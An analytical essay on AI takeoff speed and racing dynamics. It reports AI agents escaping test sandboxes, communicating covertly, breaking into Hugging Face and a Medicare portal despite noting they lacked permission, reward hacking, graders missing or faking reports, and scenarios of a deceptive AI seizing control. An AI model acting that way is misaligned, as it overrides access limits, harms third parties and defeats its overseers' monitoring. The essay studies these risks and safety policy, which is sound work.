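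Both readings fit the facts because they concern different moments. Governments took drastic action once people were dying in large numbers, but did much less beforehand, when acting would have been easier. The case for a slow takeoff depends mostly on them acting beforehand. The faulty testing policy is also an odd example for Yudkowsky to use, since it came from regulators who were too reluctant to allow something new, and the same reluctance would slow AI down.

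In an earlier online discussion, one commenter observed that most institutions had reacted to COVID-19 within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was much too slow, because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a millionfold in 60 days. A takeoff lasting several years would leave plenty of time for a two-month response, but the commenter worried that AI might never produce one obvious crisis to prompt it.

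Yudkowsky said he could not recall any history book in which a slow, messy series of events gave well-meaning people many chances to steer and everything turned out well. The ozone layer is a fairly good counterexample. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage it, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases. But the agreement took 13 years, and the gases had not become any more dangerous in the meantime.

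### The break-out of July 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test than analogies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. They communicated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

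The incident fits the expectation that weaker systems will fail first and visibly. The agents obtained some private data but did no catastrophic damage. They also wrote down their reasoning. Some noted that they were probably exceeding their permission and carried on, while others refused to take part. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that a young, clumsy AI loose on the internet sounded like science fiction, though he did not rule it out. He also doubted that people would have much insight into what an AI was thinking.

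But visible failures are of little use if nobody looks for them. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how much this mattered, so they repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had re-established their communications. A security alert led to the discovery of this activity on 19 July, more than a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and nearly eight weeks after the first signs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their staff had at first failed to notice AI systems trying to break out.

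OpenAI's failure was due less to missing knowledge than to not applying its strongest protections to these internal tests. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made the model more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems. The company's present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

The incident also shows a gap in OpenAI's 2023 strategy. The company meant to learn from releasing a series of models, but the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal one that it never intended to release. The public can get used to released models without learning anything about the stronger ones inside the laboratory.

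### An old fault in a new machine

The incident gives mixed evidence on whether lessons from simple AI systems carry over to more advanced ones. OpenAI blamed it partly on reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Its report illustrates this with a boat-racing game from about ten years earlier, in which a simple AI circled to collect targets instead of finishing the race. The agents of 2026 were also trying to cheat, in their case on a test. Researchers had identified the problem in a simple system, but after a decade of work they still had no reliable way to prevent it.

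Other evidence suggests that weaker or more artificial cases can reveal real faults. Researchers examined more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and counted 698 incidents that looked like scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved behaviour previously reported only in experiments. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over that period, while posts about the subject less than doubled.

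None of this tests Yudkowsky's case, in which an AI understands that it is being watched and hides its intentions. The training that follows such incidents might make that case more likely. In Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explains that if the program scoring an AI misses cheating, it rewards the cheating, which then becomes more common. The article also describes an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data. The AI grading its work marked some answers correct and others incorrect instead of consistently flagging the intrusion. In October another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

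OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If the graders detect most but not all bad behaviour, training will remove what they detect and may leave or reward the rest. A fall in incidents would then not show whether the models had become safer or only harder to catch.

### Did OpenAI choose to act?

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the later, reward-based stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a costly delay after a warning. Under a new OpenAI rule for the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A half-hour response would be much faster than one that took eight weeks. It would be useful even in a 100-hour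 takeoff, if the alarm went off and the AI could not prevent people from stopping it.

OpenAI was less willing to tell others. Nolan (2026) reports that it did not disclose an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki site, until Reuters reported it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already published, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That may be true, but it means public warning depended on what one company thought worth disclosing.

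Even a complete list of published incidents would include only the ones somebody noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from earlier in 2026, cautions that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases. Companies that fear falling behind their rivals may also have reasons to ignore the warnings they do receive.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

The clearest measurement of a response lag comes from Australia. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. A statistics website run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the data, and the agent bypassed the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw general health statistics and the names of internal files, but apparently no patient records.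 Ministers called the effects minor.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access. | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers the breach. | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the government. | 84 |
| November | The government accepts a review's recommendations for new rules. | more than 130 |
| 2027 | Australia's first laws specifically on AI are due to begin. | at least 197 |

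The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) gives the dates of the breach and of OpenAI's notice of it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox and said it had needed the time since August to check the facts. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

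More than half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions a proposal to make AI companies report breaches, like an existing Australian rule that gives firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. Under a similar rule, with the 72 hours counted from discovery, the government would have heard between one and about five weeks sooner. At least 47 days of the delay would have remained, and only better monitoring could have removed them.

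The Medicare case was not unusual. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents and was searching about 50 petabytes of records for more. Forlini found that most of the 19 occurred in May or June but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

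If AI doubled in capability every year, it would become about 45% more capable between the breach and the earliest date for the new laws. If it doubled every month, it would become about 90 times as capable, and the laws would address a problem that was long out of date. Some threats already develop in less than a month. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected software weakness, and that AI had cut this to about ten hours.

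Australia's government was much more willing to act than Yudkowsky would have predicted. A minor breach prompted a rapid review, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* lists compulsory incident reporting, possible criminal liability for failing to prevent harm, and a new regulator with the power to impose large penalties. But accepting recommendations is easier than passing and enforcing laws. HeadTopics adds that the agent broke no law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Australia can also do little by itself to slow development in the United States, where OpenAI trains its models.

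### Safe because they are weak

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. METR reviewed the report that October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

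METR's conclusion supports the idea that there is a period when people survive the failures of AI systems, but it is little evidence that people have used that period to make the systems safe. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that the company withheld from the public made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

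If models are safe mainly because they are weak, the margin of safety shrinks with every improvement. Suppose a model would have to become four times as capable to cause a catastrophe. If capability doubled every year, people would have two years to find a better reason to think models are safe, but if it doubled every month, they would have only two months. Nobody knows how large the real margin is, and given METR's doubts about detection, a company might pass the limit without noticing.

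Christiano now thinks there may not be much time. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers saw the same fault in the boat race and again in July, so he evidently thinks that the lesson of weak systems also applies to stronger ones. His forecast is one person's judgement, but it is striking because he is the best-known advocate of the view that there would be years of warning.

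At the pace it hopes to achieve after the Medicare breach, Australia could go from an incident to a new law about five times in three years. That is a reasonable number of chances, if governments notice each failure and learn the right lesson from it. But six months, the short end of the range that Mowshowitz attributes to Christiano, would not give a government that started today enough time to pass even one law.

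## How competition makes a transition dangerous

A company that thinks it can't risk stopping has little use for time to fix a fault. If it stops for three months to make repairs, its rivals gain three months on it, whether the takeoff lasts one year or fifteen. Disorder is therefore a separate danger from speed, and the best-known attempt to study it on its own is a short mathematical model that leaves out how long anything takes.

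### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four main terms:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

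The team with the highest c − s, its capability minus its level of safety, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams do not mind which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

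The upper limit µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which will seldom change the result if µ is 10. But if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival this way.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team takes every precaution, it scores 0.4, and the weaker team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. The stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and so on, until its safety has fallen to 0.3. At that point the weaker team can't overtake it even with no precautions. The stronger team wins, as it would have if both had been careful, but the chance of disaster is now 70%.

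If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can stop at a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team could still win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets its rival win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is just as good. In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

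This is a strong argument for coordination. If both teams agreed to take every precaution, the same team would win and nobody would face a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the weaker team would gain too, with its expected outcome rising from 0.3 to 0.5. But once the stronger team takes every precaution, the weaker one can do better still by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

### Why knowing more can be worse

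Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams, enmity and weight of capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
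| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As most people would expect, risk falls when capability matters more and when enmity declines. More surprisingly, risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. In a race between two teams with enmity e = 1 and importance of capability µ = 2, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it runs an extra one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel, so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

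A team that knows its capability is only 0.4 will win one time in five, so it has little to lose by taking extra risk. It settles for a safety level of 20%, while a team with a capability of 1.8 keeps its safety at 90%. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a strong team may also cut its precautions because it knows a rival is close behind.

Full information is sometimes safer than partial information. When enmity is low, a leader that knows its rival is far behind has little reason to hurry, so the risk in the third row falls from 56% to 42%.

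Adding teams usually raises the risk, since the leader's average margin over the runner-up shrinks. But it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but about 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries, and sum this up as "friendly teams make friendly AIs". They are more hesitant about secrecy, which might reduce risk in their model but makes it harder for teams to reach an agreement.

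### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety precautions only reduce a team's chance of winning. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If customers reject unreliable systems, extra precautions can help a team win.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on something similar. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after hearing this from a few candidates. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being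 in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this draws rivals into the race towards superintelligence as well as the one towards safer practices. In the terms of the model, safety becomes less of a competitive disadvantage, but the pressure to finish first remains.

The model also treats disaster oddly. At e = 1, a team would be indifferent between human extinction and a rival's success, although few companies can see it that way. Lower values of e are more realistic but can give strange results. If two teams each know only their own capability and µ = 1, the formula gives a disaster risk of about a third even as enmity approaches zero. Yet teams that didn't care who won would have no reason to cut their precautions. The directions of the effects are therefore more useful than the exact percentages, which mean little.

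A later model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute allows losing control of AI to be worse than losing the race. An opinion article, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes its four variables: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Two players can end up in any of four situations:

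| Situation | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause. |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will not. |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the one behind sprints to catch up. |
| Preemption | Both race. |

These situations need different remedies. Inspections can help in the Trust case, because each side will stop if it can be sure the other has stopped. They do little in the Preemption case, where both sides would race even if they could see everything. In the Subversion case, according to the article, the follower stops when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. However, this result comes from a simplified model, and a real follower may lack the chips to catch up even if it wants to.

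### When a small lead decides everything

The faster AI improves, the more a team gains by skipping precautions. If AI doubles in capability every year, a company that pauses for six weeks to take precautions falls about 8% behind, which it can hope to make up. If capability doubles every month, the company resumes work against a rival 2.6 times as capable. The same precautions put it much further behind, which has the same effect as lowering µ. A fast takeoff also makes a lead more valuable, since whoever is slightly ahead when it begins may never have a serious competitor again.

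A small lead that grows into a huge one can also reduce the danger, because the leading team then has time to take every precaution, as Drexler hoped the democracies would. But the team has to get that lead first, and the pressure to cut corners is greatest while the teams are close together.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one actor can gain a lead large enough to take complete control of the world even in a slow takeoff, when rivals have years to copy the leader. He draws an analogy with military history, in which a few months' lead in technology has rarely been decisive but a lead of several decades often has been. As progress speeds up, the same lead in calendar time means a larger gap in technology. If progress becomes twenty times as fast, a six-month lead is equivalent to ten years at the old pace.

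In the takeoff Kokotajlo describes, one developer can pull ahead of its rivals even if progress is continuous and takes years. His argument requires that lead to last. But rivals can hire the leader's staff, copy its products or steal its models, and they too speed up once they have the same tools. The leader can sell access to its best AI, which gives competitors some of the benefit, or keep it for internal research and give up income. Kokotajlo called his case, at best, one argument among many.

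WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If everyone's progress doubled in speed and those leads stayed the same in calendar time, the American lead over China would equal one to two years of progress at the old pace, which is probably not decisive. At twenty times the old pace, it would equal ten to twenty years, and Chinese leaders who expected this would have good reason to act before it happened.

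### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes one race with two endings. By late 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using an AI named Agent-4 to do most of its research. The company's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower tells the press. A Chinese project is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

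In the race ending, they make some quick repairs and carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, which becomes so useful that the government relies on it almost completely. The successor then agrees to a sham peace with its equally untrustworthy Chinese counterpart. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to weaker systems whose reasoning people can read and builds up again from there. To protect its lead, the American government gives the company the computing power of its domestic rivals. People survive, but a small group in charge of the project holds enormous power.

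Both endings are fast by any ordinary standard, since superintelligence arrives during 2028 even with the slowdown. They differ because, in the slowdown, the company delays for a few months after finding a serious fault, and its lead is large enough to let it do so. The slowdown also reduces the number of American teams, which is one of Armstrong and colleagues' remedies. It doesn't begin with an agreement with China, so the American project is still racing, but with a larger lead.

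AI 2027 is a scenario, so it can't establish how likely any of this is. Its slowdown ending assumes that researchers discover the AI's fault in time and that their repair works. If the fault had been better hidden, the same pause would have achieved nothing. If the Chinese project had been only two weeks behind, the committee might have felt unable to order the pause. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending as a plan, partly because it involves so much risk.

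### Keeping the peace by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain one another without an agreement. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for control through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and secret interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power stations or data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every country would expect this response, none would make the attempt. The proposal also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up domestic chip production.

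The great advantage of deterrence is that it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It reduces the incentive to race, because a lead is worth little if a rival will destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries could make deterrence more stable by agreeing on which actions would bring which response, and by putting data centres far from cities.

Critics, including researchers at the RAND Corporation and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when a country should act. A rival may miss the decisive step or mistake ordinary research for it. Sabotage might set a project back by only a few months, especially if the model's files survive elsewhere. A strike on a data centre could also start the war that the policy is meant to prevent.

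Speed strengthens most of these objections to deterrence. A government might need weeks to detect a project, confirm what it is doing and choose a response. It could do this if the last stage lasted a year, but not if it lasted 100 hours. A government that expected a very fast takeoff would also be tempted to strike early on weak evidence. Deterrence coordinates governments only on avoiding open bids for dominance, so it does nothing to stop a company from accidentally losing control of its AI while its own government thinks everything is fine.

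### Six weeks, fourteen days

In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down enough for safety research to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wanted independent evaluators working inside each leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Legal obstacles meant that some agreements between the companies would need government support. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

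According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China compared the proposal to a "Cold War playbook". The companies acted like players in the Trust situation, but the two governments whose cooperation matters most talked as if only winning counted.

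On 30 November Amodei announced measures that Anthropic would take alone. It has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects and that the most sensitive models will run on restricted computers, where they are harder to steal. Better security also helps preserve a lead, since a rival that steals a finished model catches up at once.

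Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because his competitors are so close. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both assessments can be right, because a company may lose sales and prestige over six weeks even though its research continues. Its next training run can then recover most of the lost progress.

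A waiting period affects the feedback loop itself, because it stops the newest AI from working on its successor. Amodei wants a law that imposes one of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Lifland gives the effect on two earlier milestones, if the wait applies throughout the takeoff:

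| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3½ to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to wait and the lost progress adds up. Gould and Bostock say the difference is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Four months is about a third of the one year that Amodei gave as the low end of what would help.

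These estimates come from the model whose inputs were largely guesses, and Lifland stresses that the ranges are wide. But the model would have to be very wrong for a 14-day wait to matter much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the same point without a computer model. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

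That comparison is unfair in one respect, because a company that stops alone does not stop the others. Lifland values the 14-day rule partly as practice. A company that has learned to separate safety research from capability research for two weeks will be better prepared to do it for six months, and can tell legislators what went wrong.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to any of this. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run for more than a month. The article says the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, but it doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice, because the company's other products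 still came out on time.

This matters more for the race than for Anthropic's reputation. In the Trust situation, a pause works because the other side can see it, so rivals who can't confirm a pause have little reason to join it. Embedded evaluators could confirm one, but Mowshowitz reports that companies promised them full employee-like access and have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets.

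### Agreeing on a measure

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on common limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose restricting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for shared rules.

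The company suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of an unseen text. Pachocki, who had proposed the idea a week earlier, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. It also says the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

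If OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores, as it has promised, its rivals will know more about its capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that can make a race more dangerous, because a follower that sees it is close may cut its precautions, and so may the leader. But this warning applies to teams that have no agreement. Once they have one, they need a common measure to tell whether anyone has crossed a threshold. The most dangerous combination would be for companies to reveal how capable their models are while hiding how carefully they built them. If a company could see that its rivals were really spending a month on testing, it would have less reason to skip its own.

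OpenAI had also called in September for national and international standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists common measurements and a shared system for reporting incidents. These would help companies and governments learn from one another's failures but, unlike a threshold, would not require anyone to slow down.

### Limits set by law

A law can bind the companies that would rather not join. Amodei's outline has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a rule that safety and security must improve before AI passes certain capability levels. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Lifland supports giving the government this authority, but he thinks limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research would be better, because nobody yet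 knows how to judge reliably whether a new model is safe.

Congress already has a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would do part of this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would coordinate the pace of every developer under American law, so no company would fall behind a domestic competitor by obeying. The bill would not bind Chinese developers, and it leaves the government to decide what the limits should be.

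Most of the bill's measures would also start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. Even that date is optimistic, because the draft has only one Republican supporter. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump may be unwilling to sign what they pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he has dismissed calls for regulation.

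Two competing bills would leave much of AI development uncoordinated. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that alone would not stop the company from using the model privately to build the next one. The most restrictive proposal, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If it worked, the ban would end the American race to superintelligence, but other countries could still pursue it.

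### Agreements between countries

Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown at home can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research immediately, which would gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Thezvi reports that Christiano, who fears a takeover within a year, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

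The AI Futures Project sets out the agreement it wants in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years by both the United States and China, with elaborate checks against cheating, while the economy keeps benefiting from existing AI. This would coordinate the two countries whose rivalry drives most of the race. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale because it requires leaders to suddenly put aside politics and self-interest.

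Verification may be as difficult as persuasion. The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear treaties. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training an AI system's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors could count chips and measure a site's power use, but they would miss an algorithm that gets more out of the same chips.

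So far governments have agreed to much less. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomes in his essay. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not oblige either side to change how it develops AI.

Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the proposal has a wider reach than any American law. If governments wrote strong rules on disclosure and independent checks, each could learn whether its rivals were cutting corners, as players in the Trust situation need to. But the announced subjects do not include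 a limit on speed, so countries could accept all four and still race as hard as before.

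## When a slower transition is more dangerous

A slower transition could be more dangerous than a fast one, although people who want limits on the pace of AI mostly assume it is safer. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology because he assumed that waiting was more dangerous. He was wrong about that deadline, but other dangers could still make waiting dangerous. A slowdown might also lead to a sudden jump later, prolong a contest between rival powers, or let people lose control so gradually that nobody tries to stop it.

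### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, so an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

People living on an island with an active volcano face a state risk from the volcano and a step risk from the voyage to the mainland. Each year they stay, they can improve their boat, but the volcano might erupt. The voyage represents the transition to superintelligence, and the volcano represents everything else that might destroy civilisation in the meantime, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease.

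Suppose, using invented figures, that the transition carries a 30% risk of catastrophe today, that every ten years of preparation halves this risk, and that all other dangers together carry a constant yearly hazard h. If people wait t years, their chance of coming through everything is

e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.3 × 2^(−t/10))

The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the transition then goes well. At the start, the transition has a 70% chance of going well, and preparation lowers the transition risk by 2.08 percentage points a year. A yearly hazard of 3% during the wait reduces the overall chance by 2.10 points a year, so waiting is slightly worse than going ahead. A hazard of 0.2% reduces it by only 0.14 points a year. In that case, people should wait until the transition risk has fallen to 2.8%, which takes about 34 years.

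| Yearly hazard from other dangers | Best delay | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | 70% |
| 1% | 12½ years | 77% |
| 0.2% | 34 years | 91% |
| 0.1% | 44 years | 94% |

Misjudging the hazard in either direction lowers the chance of survival. If people wait 34 years because they think the hazard is 0.2%, when it is really 3%, they have only a 35% chance of surviving. Going ahead at once when the hazard is 0.2% makes their chance of surviving 21 percentage points lower than if they had waited.

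The dispute is over these numbers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use an often-cited figure of 0.1% a year for the present hazard from human activity. They also cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If nature were the only other danger, the best delay in the example would be more than 140 years, so the case for hurrying depends almost entirely on dangers that people create.

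In 2014 Bostrom thought that the state risks of the present were low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10^22 stars within view and no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so at least one step from a star to such a civilisation must be extremely hard. This obstacle is called the Great Filter. A runaway AI would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would have, so AI is a poor candidate for the filter. If the filter still lies ahead of us, it is therefore probably another danger that usually strikes before a civilisation builds superintelligence.

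This is an ingenious but weak reason to think h is higher than it looks. The hard step may be in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, in which case the empty sky implies nothing about the next century. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading across the universe.

The benefit of preparation is just as uncertain. If the transition risk halves every year, the best delay at a 0.2% hazard is about seven years, because people soon have little left to gain by waiting longer. If halving the risk takes 150 years, they should not wait at all. The longest delays make sense when safety research is slow but not hopeless. That may roughly describe it now, since researchers failed to eliminate reward hacking over the past decade.

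The example is about when the transition starts. A slow takeoff also makes the transition itself last longer, like crossing the sea in a slower boat. If half-finished AI makes biological weapons easier to build or wars more likely, the hazard during the crossing may be well above the hazard on the island. If the risk of catastrophe during the transition were 1% a year, a fifteen-year takeoff would add a 14% risk, and a one-year takeoff only 1%. The extra fourteen years would have to improve people's control over AI enough to offset the added risk.

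### Whose survival counts

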